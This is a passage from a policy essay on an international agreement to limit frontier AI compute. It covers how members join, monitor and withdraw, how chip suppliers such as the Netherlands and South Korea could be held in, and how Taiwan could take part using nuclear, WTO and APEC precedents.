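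Supporters of the exemption could fairly reply that it put more Indian reactors under inspection and that India had already endured decades of restricted trade because of its choice. The case still shows that suppliers may give up on a rule when the excluded country is large and they want its business or friendship, though it doesn't show that the country loses little by waiting. A government with a growing stock of AI chips might expect members to give up their rule within a few years, because each delivery would make them more anxious to bring the country in.

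The founders could make such exceptions harder for themselves by publishing the terms for later members in advance and promising existing members any better terms that a latecomer receives. In the toy model, an extra 2 for one latecomer would then cost the founders another 26, because the thirteen countries they had already subsidised could claim the same amount. The founders would have a strong reason to refuse, and the latecomer would know it. The promise would work badly if the latecomer were essential to the agreement, which is another reason to settle terms with essential countries at the start.

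### Monitoring and decisions in a larger group

New members would share the cost of monitoring. Suppose 50 countries have enough chips to need monitoring, and each costs one unit a year to monitor, whether members inspect it or rely on intelligence services. Five founders would pay 10 units each, while 25 members would pay 2 each. If the large economies carried the early costs, as MIRI expects, other countries would have a reason to delay joining. Larger countries that joined late could repay part of the founders' costs.

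Adding members would slow decisions only if the new members could block them. If each member had a 95% chance of supporting a proposal and decided independently, two members would both support it 90% of the time, ten would all support it 60% of the time, and 25 would all support it only 28% of the time. Real governments influence one another, so these figures exaggerate the difficulty, but unanimity still becomes harder as a group grows.

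Admitting members in stages affects how the limits could end as well as how they tighten. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes a five-year agreement during which a new organisation works out the conditions for raising the training limit. If the parties cannot agree on the conditions by then, they may extend the agreement for two years or end it. A country that joined in the fourth year would have little time to influence the conditions but could still help to block them. Finke suggests that a designated group of members could decide instead. The founders would have to name that group before admitting others, or they would reopen the question of who belongs to it each time a country joined.

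### When members want to leave

Countries outside an agreement also affect how firmly its members are committed. Finke assumes that the NATO states and China have signed but some countries with a modest ability to develop AI have not. If one of those countries acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and started building a data centre, members would want to be free to respond. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends letting members withdraw at four months' notice after extraordinary events. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

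This fear has a precedent. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences. The United States left it in 2002, and President George W. Bush said the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against missiles from terrorists and "rogue" states. None of them was a party to the treaty, but the threat Bush saw from them gave Washington a reason to leave.

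MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, compared with four in Finke's. Staged accession could combine the two, with notice starting at four months while major hosts were still outside and rising to 12 once they had joined. Each accession would then make the agreement harder to leave while removing a reason to leave. Governments would have to accept this schedule when they signed, since few would agree to a longer notice period later.

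If one member leaves, others could follow. In the toy model, a group of 19 is just large enough to hold together. If one country left, each of the remaining 18 would face penalties from only 17 others and would do better outside, so the agreement would unravel. A group of 25 could lose six members and still hold together. Founders should therefore keep recruiting and paying subsidies for some time after the agreement seems able to grow by itself.

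A chip supplier's exit would be more serious than an average member's, but the effect would depend on what the supplier makes. If the Netherlands left, ASML could sell EUV machines to outsiders. Those outsiders would still need years to build a plant, and the other suppliers could refuse to sell them materials, tools and memory. As long as one essential production step remained entirely inside the agreement, outsiders could not make advanced AI chips in large numbers.

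South Korea would be harder to contain, because Samsung makes advanced processors as well as memory and could supply most of a complete AI chip. The members could stop sending parts and engineers for Samsung's chipmaking machines, but production might continue for months, and even a short period would be enough to make many chips. If a wafer holds 60 large chips and 70% of them work, 10,000 chips require about 240 wafers, and a large plant processes tens of thousands of wafers a month. South Korea would therefore need to agree, when it joined, to let inspectors stay in the plants throughout the notice period and count the chips produced.

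## How Taiwan could take part

Unlike South Korea, Taiwan, where companies make and package most advanced AI chips, cannot sign most global treaties. It has its own elected government, army and customs service, but only about a dozen states recognise it, and China claims the island. In 1971 the United Nations General Assembly transferred China's seat from the government in Taipei, officially the Republic of China, to the People's Republic. Beijing has since kept Taiwan out of most organisations that admit only states. A compute agreement therefore has to bind Taiwan's factories without calling Taiwan a state, so that China will accept it.

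Leaving Taiwan out could also punish it for something it cannot change. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that Taiwan cannot join the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention's limits on trade with non-members therefore covered Taiwanese companies too. MIRI's draft has the same flaw, because its limits on selling chipmaking equipment to non-members could prevent TSMC from buying new ASML machines even if Taiwan obeyed every rule.

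### How the IAEA came to inspect Taiwan

Taiwan was an original member of the NPT. It ceased to be a party after losing its UN seat, according to NTI, and it left the IAEA in the same year. Inspections continued because they rested on a deal with the United States, which had supplied Taiwan with nuclear equipment and fuel under a 1955 agreement. That agreement required peaceful use and gave the United States the right to check. The United States first passed this task to the IAEA in 1964. The IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement* (1972) sets out the three-way agreement that replaced the 1964 arrangement. The agency's board approved the request for the new agreement in February 1971, eight months before the UN vote.

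Under the agreement, the agency keeps a list of nuclear items. The two governments jointly report each American shipment, normally within two weeks of its arrival, and the agency adds it to the list. The list also covers plutonium made with the equipment, and any plant while it holds listed material. Taiwan may not use anything on the list for a military purpose. Inspectors audit records, measure and sample material, and check how plants operate. If Taiwan and the agency disagree about how much plutonium a reactor has produced, the agency's figure stands until they agree.

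If Taiwan breaks the rules, the IAEA's board tells it to correct the problem and can then impose penalties. The American right to inspect is suspended while the agency carries out inspections, but it resumes for any item that the agency can no longer safeguard. The United States could therefore still inspect Taiwan's reactors if an expulsion or a political disagreement at the IAEA stopped the agency from doing so. Taiwan can also take a dispute to arbitration on the same terms as the other two parties.

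The arrangement continued after the United States stopped recognising the government named in the text in 1979. The later US nuclear cooperation agreement, published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, refers instead to "the authorities on Taiwan" and has no fixed end date, though either side can leave on a year's notice. Inspectors make both routine and unannounced visits, according to *IAEA*, a page by Taiwan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission. Since 1995 the regulator has kept an expert in Taiwan's office in Austria to deal with the agency. In 1998 Taiwan accepted the stricter measures of the Additional Protocol, earlier than most IAEA members. It did so through an exchange of letters, which let it take on new duties without signing a new treaty.

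### The weapons programme that inspections did not stop

Taiwan began planning a bomb after China tested one in 1964. In 1969 it bought a research reactor from Canada, similar to the one India used for its 1974 test. A separate IAEA agreement placed the reactor under safeguards in October 1969, according to the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement* (1969). The reactor started up in 1973 at an institute that had close ties to the military and also worked on extracting plutonium from used fuel.

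Washington stopped Taiwan's nuclear weapons work twice. In 1976, after inspections and intelligence reports raised suspicions, it got Taiwan to promise not to extract plutonium, then made Taiwan's nuclear research institute dismantle equipment. Work resumed in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director and a CIA informant, left for the United States, and Washington used his evidence to make Taiwan close the institute's reactor. David Albright and Andrea Stricker, in *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program* (2018), describe the program's aim as the ability to build weapons on short notice.

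Taiwan never built a bomb, so the arrangement succeeded in the end. That outcome depended on the inspectors, a spy and the United States, which supplied Taiwan's reactor fuel and much of its security. Like China, the United States did not want Taiwan to have nuclear weapons.

### Joining as a customs territory or an economy

The World Trade Organization (WTO) offers Taiwan more than the IAEA does. Under the WTO's founding agreement, any "separate customs territory" that controls its own foreign trade can join. Taiwan joined on this basis in January 2002, three weeks after China, as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu. Taiwan has a vote and can bring complaints. In 2023 a WTO panel largely upheld its complaint about Indian tariffs on phones and other technology goods.

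A compute agreement could admit customs territories that control their own exports of AI chips, as the WTO does for trade. Taiwan could then register chips, license exports, accept inspectors in its own name and complain if other members refused to sell it chipmaking machines. But the same clause might admit Hong Kong and Macau, which are also WTO members, and give Beijing two more votes. Joining could also be slow. Taiwan applied to the WTO's predecessor in 1990 and waited twelve years, largely because China insisted on entering first.

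Taiwan belongs to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) as an "economy" under the name Chinese Taipei. Beijing had wanted Taiwan and Hong Kong to be only observers, according to *Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC)* (1991), a British Foreign and Commonwealth Office file. Other members wanted a formula that allowed full participation without compromising China's position on sovereignty. APEC recorded in 1991 that South Korea, as chair, negotiated terms under which China, Taiwan and Hong Kong joined at the same time.

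APEC's commitments are voluntary and it has no inspectors, so it could host talks about a compute agreement but not enforce one. The host of an APEC meeting can also make participation difficult. Taiwan missed the 2001 summit in Shanghai after a dispute over its envoy (魯, *一封電郵寄達的APEC邀請函*, 2026). Before this November's summit in Shenzhen, China's foreign ministry said that Taiwan could attend if it followed the one-China principle and APEC's customs (AsiaOne, *Taiwan is taking part in APEC China summit on an 'equal basis'*, 2026). According to the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網, the two sides held 17 rounds of talks about attendance, including the delegates' safety, and China kept a minister out (*爭平等尊嚴參與！兩岸為APEC磋商17次 認邀請函爭議屬特例*, 2026). Taiwan's envoy, Acer founder Stan Shih, did attend.

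The treatment of Taiwan varied even within the year. Taiwan's labour minister attended an APEC meeting in China in September and said he had the same rights as other members, according to Focus Taiwan's *Labor minister says no 'downgrading' at China APEC meeting* (2026). A compute agency would do better to hold its meetings and train its inspectors outside China, because Beijing controls who can enter the country.

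| | Nuclear arrangement | WTO | APEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's status | Partner in a side agreement, not an IAEA member | Full member, as a customs territory | Full member, as an economy |
| Binding duties | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inspections | Yes | No | No |
| Say in decisions | None in the agency; can go to arbitration | Votes and can bring complaints | Takes part in consensus |
| How China could obstruct it | Press the agency to limit contact | Delay entry; hard to remove a member afterwards | Restrict delegates when it hosts |

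### MIRI's proposal to copy the nuclear arrangement

Scher and colleagues choose the nuclear model. They would have Taiwan declare itself bound by the principles of the compute agreement and open its sites to routine or short-notice inspections, through a formal arrangement if possible. They give the idea only a few sentences in their draft and don't say who would sign for Taiwan or which of the members' rights it would have.

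Those rights matter because the draft allows supervised chipmaking only for parties. A party must also approve the team for a short-notice inspection on its territory. Taiwan would need a clause that treated it as a party for both purposes. Otherwise China could claim that its own signature covered Taiwan and that only Beijing could consent to inspections there.

The draft permits attacks on AI hardware as a last resort, which is more dangerous for Taiwan than for any other chip producer. The draft rules out annexation, but China says Taiwan is already part of China, so it could deny that occupying a chip plant was annexation. The Executive Council would review the action, but China could veto a finding against itself.

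### Whether chip-making protects Taiwan

Taiwan closed its last working nuclear power reactor in May 2025, so it has shown that it can manage without the industry that the IAEA monitors. It couldn't manage without its chip industry, which makes up 15% of GDP according to *'Silicon Shield'*, from the United States Institute of Peace.

Many people in Taiwan also think the chip industry helps prevent a war. Craig Addison's 2001 book *Silicon Shield* popularised this argument, according to the Casimir Pulaski Foundation's *180 kilometers that shape the global economy*. An attack would cut off chips the whole world needs, which gives China a reason to hold back and the United States a reason to help defend the island. Wu Jieh-min, a researcher at Taiwan's Academia Sinica, stresses the global damage a disruption would cause rather than Taiwan's technical skill, Taipei Times (2024) reported.

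Others doubt that the protection is dependable. A *Taipei Times* commentary (2022) argues that chips have deterred China but warns that boasting about them can backfire. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) calls the shield contingent, because the concentration of factories that makes other countries want to protect Taiwan also tempts them to coerce it or take control of its production. Nobody can measure how much chips have contributed to peace, since China would also have to weigh how hard an invasion would be and how the United States might respond.

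A compute agreement would probably weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield" less than it might seem. AI chips take up only a small share of advanced wafers, so the world would still need most of Taiwan's output even if Taiwan stopped making AI chips. A leak of manufacturing secrets would do more harm, because the shield depends on other countries being unable to make the same chips.

### What Taiwan has accepted so far

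Taiwan has reluctantly moved towards stricter export controls this year. As of June, unauthorised exports of AI chips to China were not a crime in Taiwan, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported that Taiwan's leaders were uneasy about restricting an industry that had made its stock market the world's fifth-largest.

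By October the government was planning to add AI servers and the latest chips to its list of controlled exports. *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* (Tom's Hardware) reports a maximum fine of about $92,500, roughly the price of three H100s, so the prison term would be the main deterrent. The economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, linked the change to commitments in this year's trade agreement with the United States, which cut tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15%. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that his ministry also plans to align its rules with the American foreign direct product rule.

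Taiwan has resisted more firmly over where chip factories are located. In 2025 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that it move half of its chipmaking capacity to the United States. Vice-Premier Cheng Li-chiun replied that Taiwan had never agreed to a 50-50 split and would not, according to Asia Times. American officials have since demanded 40% by 2028, the Stimson Center reports. In December 2025 Taiwan's deputy foreign minister said it would try to keep the most advanced technology at home, according to SpaceDaily. At a trade show this September, officials presented Taiwan as a reliable supplier willing to share the benefits with like-minded partners (AsiaOne, *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure*, 2026).

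Taiwan's position on Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, is similar to the one MIRI would give it. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* reports that Taiwan had not signed the declaration but had endorsed its principles in a joint statement with the United States in January.

### Whether Chinese inspectors could enter the fabs

China could leave nuclear inspections in Taiwan to others because the United States also wanted to keep it from getting nuclear weapons. China could not rely on the United States this way under a compute agreement. American companies buy most of Taiwan's AI chips, so if TSMC secretly made extra ones, the most likely customer would be an undeclared American data centre. China would therefore have a good reason to want its own inspectors in TSMC's plants.

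Taiwan would have equally good reasons to refuse. ISDP (2025), a Stockholm research institute, describes how China has tried to obtain Taiwan's chip technology and how Taipei has responded with laws, task forces and company investigations. Inspectors might also learn how to disable or take over a plant in a war.

Comparing production records with data-centre records would miss chips that appear in neither. If Taiwan's packaging plants reported five million AI chips and the world's data centres registered five million, the totals would match even if another 50,000 had left a plant unrecorded and gone to a secret site. China therefore needs someone it trusts to be present where workers join processors to memory, but that person need not be Chinese. Beijing and Taipei could each approve a pool of inspectors from other countries, and the agency could choose among them at random. IAEA rules already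 let a government reject an individual inspector. Chinese engineers could also examine the counting equipment before it was sealed and shipped to Taiwan.

The draft would also need to limit what the agency shares about Taiwanese plants, because it gives the United States and China everything the agency learns. The agency could pass on chip counts, serial numbers and destinations but withhold yields and process data. China might object that it could not check the agency's conclusions. It could also reasonably ask for the same limits on what the United States learns about Chinese plants.

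### What Taiwan could ask for

None of these sources sets out terms for Taiwan, so the suggestions here are inferred from its position and the precedents. Taiwan's first demand should be equal access to machines, materials and repairs as long as it complies. One model is the Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-members that met its limits.

Taiwan could also insist that inspectors get Taipei's permission, that it can reject any inspector, and that an arbitrator hears its complaints. The nuclear arrangement supports all three demands. A vote would be harder to get, but Taiwan could ask for a technical representative in the agency and advance notice of any rule that affects its plants. Without a vote on production limits, it would have a stronger claim to a guaranteed share of the permitted output.

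The agreement should state that nothing in it affects either side's claims about sovereignty, and that no member may use it to justify force against Taiwan. China would resist the second promise, but without it Taiwan would be helping to write an agreement that could be used as a legal excuse to attack it. Taiwan could not realistically expect a new American defence treaty as well, because China would almost certainly leave the negotiations. It could more plausibly ask the United States to promise not to trade existing arms sales or support for China's signature.

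Under the nuclear agreement, the United States resumes inspections if the IAEA cannot continue. A chip agreement would need a different backup inspector, because China would not trust Americans to count chips bound for America. Singapore or Switzerland might be acceptable to both China and the United States. Taiwan should settle all of these terms before it opens its plants to inspectors, while both powers still need its consent.
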